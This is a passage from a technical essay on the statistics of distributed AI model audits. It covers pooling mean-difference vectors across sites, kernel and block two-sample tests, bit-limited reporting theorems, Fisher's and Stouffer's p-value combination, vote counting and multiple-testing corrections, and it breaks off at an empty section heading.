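The product $z_j \cdot z_k$ multiplies two sites' entries for each behaviour and adds up the results. It tends to be positive when both sites observe the same behaviours moving in the same direction, and it averages zero when nothing has changed. A centre that receives only lengths can calculate the first sum but not the second, so it knows how far each site's results were from zero but not whether the sites agree.

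The distributions of the pooled statistic and the sum of local statistics determine how much power is lost. Let L be the squared length of the true shift, measured in standard errors of the pooled data. Then $\|z\|^2$ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and noncentrality L, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. Each local squared length has d degrees of freedom and noncentrality L/m, so their sum has md degrees of freedom and noncentrality L. Both statistics have the same signal, L, but the sum of local squared lengths contains m times as many squared noise terms.

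With no shift, a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of √(2d). The signal-to-noise ratios are therefore

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{2d}} \quad \text{for the centralised test}, \qquad \frac{L}{\sqrt{2md}} \quad \text{for the sum of local lengths}.$$

Squaring at the sites divides the ratio by √m.

Suppose ten sites each run 400 prompts on each version and record 20 scores, and let L be 20. If the shift is spread evenly, every mean score moves by one pooled standard error, which is about 2% of the standard deviation of a single score and too small to notice in any one behaviour. Together, the 20 changes raise the expected value of $\|z\|^2$ from 20 to 40. The centralised test reports a shift when $\|z\|^2$ exceeds 31.4, and its power is 77.5%.

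When nothing has changed, the sum of the ten local squared lengths averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. The shift raises the average to 220, which is still below the detection threshold of 234, so the test has a power of 25.5%. A single site testing alone would have a power of 9.6%. The sum omits the products between sites, which supply 18 of the expected rise of 20 in the pooled squared length.

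The loss grows as the same 8,000 runs are spread over more sites:

| Sites | Prompts per version at each site | Power of the sum of local squared lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 78% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 61% |
| 5 | 800 | 38% |
| 10 | 400 | 26% |
| 100 | 40 | 9% |

The centralised test has 78% power in every row. The auditors would need about 21,000 runs instead of 8,000 to reach that power with ten sites and local squared lengths.

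### Pooling before squaring

The remedy is for each site to send its vector of d mean differences instead of the vector's length. The centre adds the vectors entry by entry, divides by √m and has exactly the z that it would have calculated from all the scores. In the example, each auditor sends 20 numbers instead of one, and power returns to 77.5%. (A strict limit on the number of bits is a separate problem.)

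Real scores may be correlated, for example because toxic answers are also longer, so each site should also send the scores' covariance matrix, which has 210 distinct entries for 20 scores. Sites of different sizes should send raw mean differences and their numbers of prompts, so that the centre can weight the differences. Sites can send all of these statistics without sharing transcripts.

If the auditors can predict the direction of the shift, each site needs to send only one number. Suppose they expect all 20 scores to move by the same amount in the same direction. Each site adds up the entries of its vector, keeping their signs, and the centre adds the sites' totals. This test has 99% power if the prediction is right, compared with 77.5% for the test for shifts in any direction. But its power falls to the 5% false-alarm rate if the true shift is perpendicular to the predicted one, as when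 half the scores rise and the other half fall by the same amount.

Local squared lengths do better in one situation, when each site's shift has the same length as before but is perpendicular to all the others. The products between sites then average zero, so pooling the vectors adds almost nothing. The pooled test has 9.6% power, compared with 25.5% for the sum of local squared lengths. A centre can run both tests only if it holds the vectors, and it then needs a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

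Chen and Peng give a general rule that covers both averages and squared lengths. They consider statistics that can be written as

$$T = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(X_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\beta(X_i, X_j) + R,$$

where θ is the true value, α is what each observation contributes alone, β is what each pair contributes, and R is a remainder. Averaging the statistic over m sites leaves the α terms untouched. It drops every pair whose members are at different sites and gives more weight to the pairs that remain. Apart from the remainder, the variance becomes

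$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{m\,\sigma_\beta^2}{2n^2},$$

where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and $\sigma_\beta^2$ are the variances of the α and β terms. With all the data in one place, the second term lacks the factor m. If $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is positive, the first term dominates and the factor hardly matters. If it is zero, the second term is all there is. The variance is then m times larger and the standard deviation √m times larger, as in the example.

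For a squared length, α vanishes exactly when there is no shift. Testers set the threshold for that case, so the threshold has to rise, even though a large shift would look much the same either way. Some statistics built from pairs avoid this problem because their α terms do not vanish. *Refined Berry-Esseen bounds under local dependence* (2026) describes a 2010 theorem by Lin and Xi that covers such statistics as long as the number of sites is small compared with n. The sample variance is usually one of them, so auditors who want to know whether a model's toxicity has become more erratic could average their local variances with little loss of power.

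### Kernel tests

Choosing 20 scores in advance is awkward, since a shift may appear in something nobody thought to score. Kernel two-sample tests avoid the choice. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two outputs are, for instance close to 1 for near-identical ones and close to 0 for very different ones. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

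where x and x′ are outputs of the baseline version and y and y′ outputs of the current one. If outputs resemble others from the same version more than they resemble those of the other version, the result is positive. For suitable kernels it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, possibly infinitely long, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two versions' mean feature vectors. Because MMD² is also a squared length, kernel tests lose power in the same way when each site calculates its own statistic.

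To save computing time, Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko (2013), in *B-tests*, split the data into blocks, calculated MMD² within each block and averaged the results. The full test compares every pair of observations, and its threshold is hard to calculate because the statistic has a complicated distribution when nothing has changed. An average over many blocks is approximately normally distributed, so the threshold comes from a standard table. With 2,000 samples, a block test took 0.06 seconds. A full test took 129 seconds when it found its threshold by resampling and 0.3 seconds when it used a rougher approximation.

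Saving time required more data. The task was to distinguish two patterns of points that differed only in the shape of their clusters, and the measure was the number of samples needed to keep both false alarms and misses at 5%.

| Comparisons used | Samples needed from each distribution |
|---|---|
| All pairs | about 190 |
| Within blocks of about 30 | 886 |
| Within blocks of 8 | 3,850 |
| Within blocks of 2 | 26,400 |

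With blocks of 30 there were about 30 blocks, and the block test needed 4.7 times as many samples as the full test. The theory above predicts a factor of about √30, or 5.5, for a shift that is hard to detect. The choice of kernel mattered even more. When Zaremba and colleagues set the kernel's width by a common rule of thumb, the block test failed to reach these error rates even with 60,000 samples.

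Ramdas and colleagues worked out the loss for data with many dimensions in which only the means differ. For a Gaussian kernel with a wide enough width and a small shift, the power with m blocks is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{\sqrt{2md}} - 1.645\right)$$

at a 5% false-alarm rate. Setting m to 1 gives the full test, so the blocks again divide the signal-to-noise ratio by √m. If the shift is large enough, both tests find it almost every time and the difference disappears. In their simulations, they raised the number of dimensions and the number of samples together from 40 to 200. The power of the full tests rose, while that of tests with blocks of two stayed flat.

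Later papers criticise block tests on these grounds. Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, point out that block tests typically lose more than a constant factor and are not rate-optimal. A test is rate-optimal if its detection threshold shrinks with the sample size as fast as any test's can. The criticism applies when the number of blocks grows with the data, as it must for the normal approximation to hold. With ten auditors, the number of blocks stays at ten however many prompts they run, so their loss, though substantial, stays at a factor of √10 in the signal-to-noise ratio.

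*A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) splits the data into two halves and keeps only the comparisons between halves, which a two-block test discards. The test loses a factor of only about √2 in power and, like a block test, gets its threshold from the normal distribution. The Gaussian example gives the same factor for two sites. For ten sites, the products between sites alone would retain 95% of the centralised signal-to-noise ratio, compared with 32% for the local squared lengths.

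With a finite list of scores, two auditors could run a version of this test. The first auditor sends the second its vector of mean differences. The second uses that vector as weights to combine the scores of each of its own transcripts into a single number, then tests whether the average of that number differs between the two model versions. The second auditor never has to reveal its own vector.

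Zaremba and colleagues had all their data on one computer and skipped the comparisons between blocks to save time. Auditors skip them because nobody holds transcripts from more than one site. In both cases the statistic is an average of local statistics, and the extra variance depends on which pairs are missing, whatever the reason. Chen and Peng also allow the data to be divided by random sampling or by storage in different places. But random blocks all come from one population, while auditors write their own prompts. The √m result carries over if each site compares the model versions on its own prompts, and if the shift and the spread of the scores are about the same at every site.

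A block test makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is short, because the analyst can make up the lost power with more samples. Auditors of a frontier model have little reason to accept that loss, since transcripts are expensive and the test needs little computation. They could avoid it by pooling mean feature vectors, but a kernel with infinitely many features has no finite mean vector to send. They would therefore have to agree on a finite list of features, and that list would determine which shifts they can detect.

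## How much must each auditor send?

The centre can run the centralised test if each site sends its vector of mean differences, but not if each sends only the vector's length. Sites could also send something in between, such as a rounded vector, a few of its entries, or the length with a hint about direction. Statisticians compare these reports by counting bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a verdict takes one bit and a number with three significant digits takes about ten. Limiting each site to b bits raises the detection threshold by an amount that depends on b, the number of sites m and the number of behaviours d.

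### Networks of sensors

Engineers first met this problem with radar and sonar sensors. Robert Tenney and Nils Sandell extended detection theory to several sensors in 1981, and Tsitsiklis later surveyed the field in *Decentralized Detection*. Each sensor turns its observation into one of a few possible messages, and a fusion centre uses the messages to choose between hypotheses. If the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the best message depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The sensor divides the possible ratios into intervals and sends the number of the interval that contains its ratio.

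Tsitsiklis warns against treating a sensor's message as its own decision, because the messages that help the centre most may be very poor local decisions. Suppose half of the baseline version's answers are short, half are long and none are harmful, while the current version gives 48% short answers, 51% long ones and 1% harmful ones. Each of many sites looks at one answer and sends one bit. If the bit is the site's best guess about which version produced the answer, the site guesses "current" when the answer is long or harmful, and is right 51% of the time. If the bit instead reports only whether the answer was harmful, reading it as a guess about the version would be right 50.5% of the time. But to detect the change with 80% power, the centre needs about 3,900 best guesses and only 161 bits that report whether the answer was harmful, because the baseline version never produces a harmful answer.

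The example is adapted from Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, who asked how much a well-chosen short message costs when both hypotheses are fully specified. Let n* be the number of observations that someone with the full data would need. If each observation becomes one of $D = 2^b$ messages, the number needed is at most a constant times

$$n^* \max\left(1, \frac{\log n^*}{D}\right).$$

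In some cases no choice of messages does better. For n* = 10,000 the logarithm is between 9 and 14, depending on its base, so with four bits (16 possible messages) only the constant remains. The best earlier bound, for one-bit guesses like those in the example, was of order n* squared. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extended the result to cases where one hypothesis is much less likely than the other or one kind of error matters more.

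Auditors rarely have two fully specified hypotheses, since they don't know what a shift will look like. Pensia and colleagues show that identifying the right one of M candidate distributions takes about log M observations with full data, but can take about M with short messages, even if each site sees the earlier messages before it chooses its own. The likelihood-ratio rule also fails, because Tsitsiklis's result requires independent observations. If the auditors know only that some shift has occurred, a rise in toxicity at one site makes a rise at another more likely, so the observations aren't independent.

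Information theorists took another approach, starting with *Hypothesis Testing with Communication Constraints* (Ahlswede and Csiszár, 1986). Two sites hold long streams of paired observations, and one site compresses its stream to a fixed number of bits per observation. The aim is to find how fast the chance of a miss falls as the streams grow. More recently, *Distributed Detection under Stringent Resource Constraints* (Bounhar, Sarkiss and Wigger, 2026) considers sensors whose messages grow more slowly than their data. A typical question in this field is whether the two streams are related, but auditors want to know whether the scores at each site have changed. With endless data, one site could detect that change alone and announce it with a single bit. Auditors have limited data, so the important question for them is how small a shift they can detect.

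### The detection threshold with b bits per site

Szabó, Vuursteen and van Zanten (2022), in *Optimal High-Dimensional and Nonparametric Distributed Testing under Communication Constraints*, answered that question for a shift in an unknown direction. Their model is the Gaussian one from the previous section, with equal amounts of data and the same shift at every site. Each site sends b bits once, without seeing the other reports. Let ρ be the length of the smallest shift that the centre can detect reliably whatever its direction. Then, up to a constant,

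$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{n}\,\min\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{b}},\ \sqrt m\right) \quad \text{with shared randomness},$$

$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{n}\,\min\!\left(\frac{d}{b},\ \sqrt m\right) \quad \text{without it}.$$

A budget above d counts as d. Shared randomness means that all the sites and the centre know the same random seed.

The factor √d/n is the squared threshold of the centralised test. Because n is in the denominator, the other factor in each formula is how many times more data the sites need to match that test. The √m is the loss from squaring at the sites, derived in the previous section. It is now a ceiling, because one bit per site is enough to keep the loss from exceeding √m. The terms √(d/b) and d/b are the loss from using b bits to cover d behaviours.

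More bits lower the threshold only once they bring the second of these factors below √m. This requires a total budget mb above d if the sites share a seed, or b above d/√m if they don't. Below those points, allowing each site 50 bits gives the same threshold as allowing it one, up to a constant factor. A test can work with so few bits because it only has to produce a yes or a no. An estimate has to describe d numbers, so if the total budget is far below d, the centre cannot estimate the vector accurately however much data the sites collect.

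### Three ways to spend the bits

To prove that the thresholds are attainable, Szabó and colleagues construct reports that reach them. The simplest report is one random bit based on the site's p-value. Each site calculates the squared length of its standardised vector and finds its p-value from the chi-squared distribution. It then sends a 1 with probability one minus the p-value, so a p-value of 0.13 gives a 1 with probability 0.87. If nothing has changed, every bit is a fair coin toss. A shift makes a 1 more likely at every site, so the centre counts the 1s.

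Let L again be the squared length of the shift, measured in standard errors of the pooled data. It is only L/m in the standard errors of a single auditor's data, where the noise is of order √d, so each auditor's chance of sending a 1 rises by about $L/(m\sqrt d)$. The expected number of 1s from all m auditors then rises by about $L/\sqrt d$, while random variation in that number is about √m. The centre can therefore detect the shift if L is larger than about √(md), which is the threshold with the factor √m.

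If the total budget is large and the sites share a seed, they can do better by reporting on the same random directions. They use the seed to draw one random rotation of d-dimensional space. Each site rotates its vector, so that every new coordinate mixes all d behaviours, and sends the signs of the first b coordinates. When nothing has changed, the sites agree on a sign only by chance, and a shift makes them more likely to agree. For each coordinate, the centre counts the positive signs, subtracts m/2 and squares the result, then adds up the squares across coordinates. The sum reflects how often the sites agree, and this information is lost when each site squares its own vector first.

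The factor √(d/b) follows from a short calculation. On average, b random directions contain a share b/d of the shift's squared length, and the noise comes from b squared terms instead of d. Apart from a constant for using signs, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{L\,b/d}{\sqrt{2b}} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{\frac{b}{d}},$$

compared with $L/\sqrt{2d}$ for the centralised test.

The rotation is meant to prevent blind spots. If all sites reported the same 250 of 1,000 behaviours, they would miss any shift in the other 750. With a random rotation, no shift is sure to escape detection, provided that nobody chose it with the rotation in mind. Auditors would therefore have to draw the seed after the developer had finished the current version, or keep it secret until then.

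Without a shared seed, the sites can divide the behaviours among themselves. Each site sends the signs of b entries of its vector, following a fixed list that assigns each of the d behaviours to about mb/d sites. The centre then has, in effect, only b/d of the data, and its signal-to-noise ratio is lower by the full factor d/b.

Signs also give a large change in one behaviour little more weight than a moderate one, because once all sites report an increase, a bigger increase doesn't change their signs. Where the budget allows, Szabó and colleagues therefore reserve half the bits for another test. The site squares each entry, converts the squares into random bits as in the p-value method, and sends the total number of 1s, which is higher when entries are large. The centre reports a shift if either test detects one.

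### Why no report does better

To show that no method can beat these thresholds, Szabó and colleagues replace the unknown shift with a random one drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the reports then look almost the same as they would with no shift, no test can tell the two cases apart.

The reports can provide two kinds of evidence of a shift. First, a site can detect on its own that its vector is too long. Over all sites, this evidence is at most of order $L^2/(md)$, whatever the budget. Second, the reports together can show that the sites moved in the same direction. With b bits, the centre can recover roughly b coordinates' worth of a site's vector, which limits this evidence to order $L^2 b/d^2$. A test can work only if at least one of these quantities is of order 1, so L must reach √(md) or d/√b. The smaller of these is the threshold with a shared seed. The hardest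 part of the proof is showing that no combination of reports can provide more joint evidence than these bounds allow.

Without a shared seed, anyone can know in advance which directions the reports cover worst, and the proof places the random shift in those directions. The joint evidence is then at most of order $L^2 b^2/d^3$, so L has to reach $d^{3/2}/b$ instead. A shared seed prevents this because the badly covered directions change with every draw.

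### Ten sites and 1,000 behaviours

Suppose ten sites score 1,000 behaviours, so the ceiling, √m, is about 3.2. If each site sends one bit, √(d/b) is 31.6 and d/b is 1,000. Both exceed the ceiling, so the sites need 3.2 times as much data as the centralised test, with or without a seed. If each site sends 250 bits, √(d/b) is 2 and d/b is 4, so sites with a seed need twice as much data and sites without one still need 3.2 times as much. Without a seed, each site must send more than 316 bits to reduce that factor. If each site sends 1,000 bits, both factors are 1 and the sites need no extra data. If the centralised test took 8,000 runs, the sites would need about 25,000 runs with one bit each, 16,000 with 250 bits each and a seed, and 8,000 with 1,000 bits each.

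These figures leave out the constants, which matter when there are only ten sites. The next table compares the figures with approximate calculations for specific reports, at a false-alarm rate of about 5% and 80% power.

| What each site sends | Bits | Data needed, from the formula | Data needed, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random bit based on its p-value | 1 | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| The squared length of its vector | about 13 | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
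| 250 signs after a shared rotation | 250 | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| The signs of all 1,000 entries | 1,000 | the same | 1.7 times |
| All 1,000 entries, to three digits | about 10,000 | the same | the same |

A site working alone would need ten times as much data, so even the random bits are worth collecting. A site that can send a dozen more bits should send the squared length itself. Szabó and colleagues mention this option and note that about log₂ n bits are enough.

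The signs do worse than the formula suggests because rounding a number to its sign discards about 36% of its information when the shift is small. With ten sites, this loss cancels the advantage of the shared rotation, and the squared length does slightly better with a twentieth of the bits. The signs do better when there are more sites. With 100 sites, 250 rotated signs need about 3.3 times as much data as the centralised test, compared with 9.6 times for squared lengths.

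Simulations for one-bit reports show the same reversal. *Optimal distributed composite testing in high-dimensional Gaussian models with 1-bit communication* (Szabó, Vuursteen and van Zanten, 2022) compares the p-value bit with the sign of each site's vector along one shared random direction. The simulations used 10,000 observations and 100 datasets at each size of shift. With 50 sites and 500 dimensions, the p-value bits detected shifts better. With 5,000 sites and five dimensions, the shared-direction bits detected much smaller shifts than the p-value bits did. In theory, the crossover for one-bit reports comes where the number of sites equals the number of dimensions, and few audits will have more sites than behaviours.

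### Not knowing how fine the scores should be

These calculations assume the auditors have already chosen d behaviours. Sometimes they must also decide how finely to measure. If they want to know whether a model's failure rate has changed at any point in a long conversation, for example, the change is a curve rather than a list of numbers. A few averages over long stretches of the conversation are enough to describe a smooth curve, but a sudden jump at one point requires many averages over short stretches.

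Szabó and colleagues extended their theorem to such curves. If the sites know how smooth the change is, the centre can detect any fixed change with enough data, even from one bit per site, and with many sites it does better than any single site could. If they don't know, they must test several levels of detail at once. This is only slightly harder for someone with all the data, by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Sites that can send only a limited number of bits must split them among about log n tests. At intermediate bit limits, they need about √(log n) times as many observations with a shared seed, and log n times as many without one. For n = 8,000, those factors are about 3 and 9, again up to constants. With fewer than log n bits, a site cannot report on every level of detail, and the best plan is to assign different levels to different sites.

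### Short seeds and unequal auditors

A random rotation of 1,000-dimensional space requires, in principle, infinitely many random bits. Canonne and Nimitt (2026), in *Distributed Gaussian Mean Testing under Communication Constraints*, showed in May that a very short seed does almost as well. They replace the rotation with a simpler operation, in which each site divides its vector into blocks and uses the seed to decide which blocks to multiply by −1. The site then multiplies the whole vector by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed square table whose entries are all plus or minus the same number and whose rows are perpendicular. Each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, as it would after a rotation. The site sends the signs of the first few new coordinates.

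For 1,024 behaviours in blocks of 256, the sites have to share at most 8 random bits, which is about one typed character. In general, a seed of order log(d/b) bits is enough to reach the threshold for unlimited shared randomness. Shorter seeds give something in between. If each site has one observation and the sites share s random bits, the number of sites they need is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{b\,\rho^2}\sqrt{\max\!\left(\frac{d}{2^{cs}},\ b\right)},$$

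where c is a positive constant. Each extra bit of seed shrinks d/2^{cs} by a fixed factor until b is larger, and after that more randomness is useless.

Using a short seed weakens the guarantee for any one draw. Canonne and Nimitt prove only that, with probability at least 32%, the coordinates the sites keep contain at least a hundredth of their expected share of the shift. Their protocol therefore uses seven independent draws, divides the bits and the data among them, and reports a shift if the test on any draw detects one.

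They also allow the sites to differ. If site j has $n_j$ observations, the protocol works when

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq k}\sqrt{n_j n_k} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d}{\sqrt b\,\rho^2}$$

for some constant C, provided that each site has at least some minimum amount of data but not so much that the signs stop responding to the shift. For a fixed total, the left side is largest when all sites have the same amount. Ten sites with 800 runs each give 7,200. If one site has 4,400 runs and the other nine have 400 each, the total is still 8,000 but the left side falls to about 5,270, as if the auditors had thrown away 27% of their runs.

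The loss occurs because the centre gives every sign the same weight, even though a site with eleven times as much data as another sends more reliable signs. When sites send their mean differences instead, the centre can weight them by precision, and the uneven split causes no loss. Canonne and Nimitt say only that balance is better for their protocol, and they don't prove that every protocol suffers from imbalance.

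The same caution applies to unequal budgets. If each site has one observation and site j may send $b_j$ bits, their sufficient condition is

$$\frac{\sum_j b_j}{\sqrt{\max_j b_j}} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d}{\rho^2}.$$

The protocol keeps as many coordinates as the largest budget allows, and the sites take turns filling in rows of that length. Ten sites with 100 bits each give a value of 100 on the left side of the condition. One site with 550 bits and nine with 50 have the same total, but the left side is only 43. If the large site ignored 500 of its bits, the left side would rise to 71. Extra bits cannot make detection harder, since a site can ignore them, so in this example the condition reflects how the protocol divides the work.

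### What limits a real audit

A budget of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. A table of 1,000 mean differences to three digits takes little more than a kilobyte. If the scores are correlated, their covariance matrix adds 500,500 distinct entries, which fit in less than a megabyte. Any auditor who is allowed to send a table of results therefore has enough bandwidth to avoid the losses described in this section.

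Disclosure rules can limit auditors more tightly than bandwidth does. An agreement might let an auditor publish a verdict but not the results behind it, which limits its report to one bit however fast its internet connection is. By the theorem, with ten sites and an unknown direction of shift, even the best one-bit report needs roughly three times as much data as the centralised test, up to the constant. For an audit of 8,000 runs, that means about 17,000 more. If the auditors negotiate for permission to send more, they should ask to send results for each behaviour, because reporting the same length to more digits will gain them little after the first dozen bits.

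The number of bits in a report is a poor measure of how sensitive it is. A thousand average scores for tone and length may contain nothing sensitive, but one bit can be enough to reveal that a model helps with a particular attack. A rule that limits auditors to short reports can therefore reduce statistical power without protecting much.

The constants in the proofs don't help in planning an audit. In the one-bit paper by Szabó and colleagues, the proof that p-value bits work applies only to more than about 283,000 sites, for false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at most 10%. For fewer sites, the proof relies on one site's own test and absorbs the loss into the constant. The squared threshold then lies somewhere between 0.002 and 50 trillion times the rate in the formula. Szabó and colleagues did not try to make these numbers tight, and their simulations with 50 sites worked well. But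 to work out how many prompts to run, auditors have to calculate the power for their own number of sites, as in the table above, or simulate it.

The Gaussian model describes average toxicity over hundreds of prompts well, but not rare failures. The difference between two small failure counts is also often zero, so the site has no sign to send. The site has no reason to compress the counts anyway, because two counts below 512 take only 18 bits.

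The model also assumes that every site sees the same shift. This matters most for the rotated signs, which work only if the sites move in the same direction. If the shift affects cyberattack prompts and only one of ten sites tests those, the other nine send random signs, and the centre doesn't see the agreement it is looking for. The p-value bits don't depend on a common direction, but a single site can change their total by only one.

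Finally, the theorem covers sites that report once and at the same time, but auditors can talk to each other, as in the previous section's two-auditor test. There, the second auditor's report would take about ten bits however many behaviours they scored, although the first would still have to disclose its whole vector.

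## What is lost when auditors share only p-values or verdicts?

An auditor who isn't allowed to release failure counts may still be allowed to release a p-value or a verdict. Statisticians have combined p-values from separate studies since the 1930s, often because the studies published little else. For a single pass/fail score, p-values can detect a shift nearly as well as counts if the centre also knows whether the failure rate rose or fell. Sharing only verdicts loses much more, especially if the centre waits for the auditors to agree before reporting a shift.

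### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

If a model hasn't changed, a site's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method tests whether the product of the sites' p-values is smaller than chance would make it. The centre calculates

$$X = -2\sum_j \ln p_j$$

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

Stouffer's method, which began as a footnote according to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), adds up z-scores instead. Each site calculates a one-sided p-value, which is small if the failure rate rose and close to 1 if it fell. The centre converts it to a z-score and combines the scores:

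$$z_j = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_j), \qquad Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j z_j.$$

With no shift, Z follows the standard normal curve. Rises and falls have opposite signs, so they cancel.

In the five-site example, suppose every site sees exactly the expected number of failures, 8 and then 16. Each z-score is 1.66 and each two-sided p-value is 0.10, so no site would report a shift. Combining the z-scores with Stouffer's method gives Z = 3.71 and a p-value of 0.0002, the same as pooling the counts. Applying Fisher's method to the two-sided p-values gives only 0.01. Two-sided p-values are the same for a rise as for a fall, so the centre cannot tell from them that all five sites moved in the same direction.

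The table compares the power of several reports in this example, using the normal approximation.

| What each site sends | When the centre reports a shift | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Failure counts | Pooled test is significant | 0.96 |
| Signed z-score | Stouffer's method is significant | 0.96 |
| Two-sided p-value | Fisher's method is significant | 0.84 |
| Verdict at the 5% level | At least two of five sites found a shift | 0.63 |
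| Verdict at the 5% level | At least three of five did | 0.28 |
| Verdict at the 5% level | All five did | 0.008 |

Signed z-scores do so well because Stouffer's Z, with each z-score weighted by the inverse of its standard error, equals the precision-weighted average shift divided by that average's standard error. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives this identity for two trials. Sites of equal size need no weights. Otherwise, each site should also send its standard error, or at least its number of prompts. With the previous section's uneven split of 8,000 runs, equal weights would lose as much power as discarding 24% of the runs.

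Fisher's method works better than Stouffer's when one auditor has nearly all the evidence. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, compared the two on invented results from five studies. When every p-value was 0.1, Stouffer's method gave a combined p-value of 0.002 and Fisher's gave 0.01. When one p-value was 10⁻²⁰ and the other four were 0.9, Fisher's gave 10⁻¹⁵ and Stouffer's only 0.03. Auditors who fear a shift that only one of them tests for might therefore prefer Fisher's. They have to choose before they see the results, and no formula is best against every kind of shift. In one set of simulations by Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, a formula due to Karl Pearson clearly performed best and Fisher's did poorly.

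Both methods work poorly when failures are rare. An exact test on a small table can produce only a few different p-values, and a site that sees no failures gets a p-value of exactly 1. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) points out that a single such site makes Stouffer's combined p-value exactly 1, whatever the others found. A single site can't do this to Fisher's method, but that method also misses the shift in the earlier example of 100 small sites with 5 failures before an update and 20 after it. In that example, 75 sites saw no failures, and Fisher's combined p-value is practically 1 when the centre uses the standard chi-squared table, compared with 0.003 from the counts.

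Both methods also require valid p-values, and the centre cannot check their validity from the p-values alone. Many auditors use a language model to score transcripts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on such a judge's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters. If all the auditors use the same judge, its errors may be in the same direction at every site, and pooling would then make a false alarm more likely. Arawjo recommends estimating the judge's bias from a small sample of human labels and correcting the test before calculating the p-value.

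### Counting verdicts

The table's rule of at least two sites out of five has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Requiring only one would raise that rate to 23%, so two is the smallest count the centre can use at the 5% level. The rule's power is 0.63, much better than the 0.38 of a single site. But it treats a p-value of 0.06 the same as one of 0.9, and a p-value of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.04.

Reviewers often use an informal version of this method, called vote counting, in which they conclude that an effect exists if most studies found it. According to *Multivariate Meta-Analysis* (2008), Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that more evidence can make vote counting less accurate. If each site has a 38% chance of detecting a real shift (a power of 0.38), the chance that more than half of them detect it is 28% with five sites but about 3% with 50. As the number of sites grows, the share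 with significant results settles at 38%, so a majority becomes less likely.

The centre can avoid this by calculating how many false alarms to expect by chance. With no shift, 50 sites would average 2.5 false alarms, and would produce six or more less than 4% of the time. If the centre required six verdicts of a shift instead of 26, it would detect the shift almost every time.

McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for medical reviews. They accept counting how many studies point in each direction, because each direction is equally likely if there is no effect. They also warn that combined p-values don't measure the size of an effect, and that a significant combined result may come from a single study.

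Song and Tseng compared these methods on real gene data, allowing about 5% of the reported genes to be false discoveries. In nine studies of depression, Fisher's method found 1,124 genes whose activity differed between patients and controls, Stouffer's found 1,423 and vote counting found none. In 16 diabetes studies, the numbers were 1,698, 1,492 and none. Nobody knows which genes truly differ, so these counts don't show which method is most accurate. Vote counting also looks for genes that differ in many studies, whereas one study can be enough for Fisher's method, so some of the gap comes from its stricter criterion.

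### Testing many behaviours at once

Auditors usually want to know which behaviours changed as well as whether any did. If they test 20 behaviours separately at the 5% level, they should expect one false alarm on average from an unchanged model. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm across the tests. Bonferroni's correction keeps it to at most 5% by testing each of d behaviours at 5%/d, however the behaviours are correlated. Holm's refinement gives the same protection and never has less power.

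Bonferroni's correction raises the number of prompts auditors need. For 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that it multiplies the sample needed for a given comparison by 2.11. The same formula gives a factor of 1.9 for 20 behaviours.

Testing each score separately can also detect a shift more or less often than a single test of the whole vector, depending on how the shift is spread across the scores. In the earlier example of ten sites and 20 scores, the pooled squared length detected the shift 77.5% of the time. Bonferroni-corrected tests on the pooled scores flag at least one score only 35% of the time if the shift is spread evenly over all 20, but about 93% of the time if the whole shift is in one score.

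Auditors screening many behaviours for further study can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the behaviours they report. This matters most when an AI system proposes the behaviours after looking at the model's outputs. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured false discovery rates between 40% and 95% for existing methods of this kind on language and image models. They then used half the queries to propose behaviours and half to test them on fresh outputs, with a procedure based on e-values. This lowered the rate to about the intended 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

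### How much a coarse p-value costs

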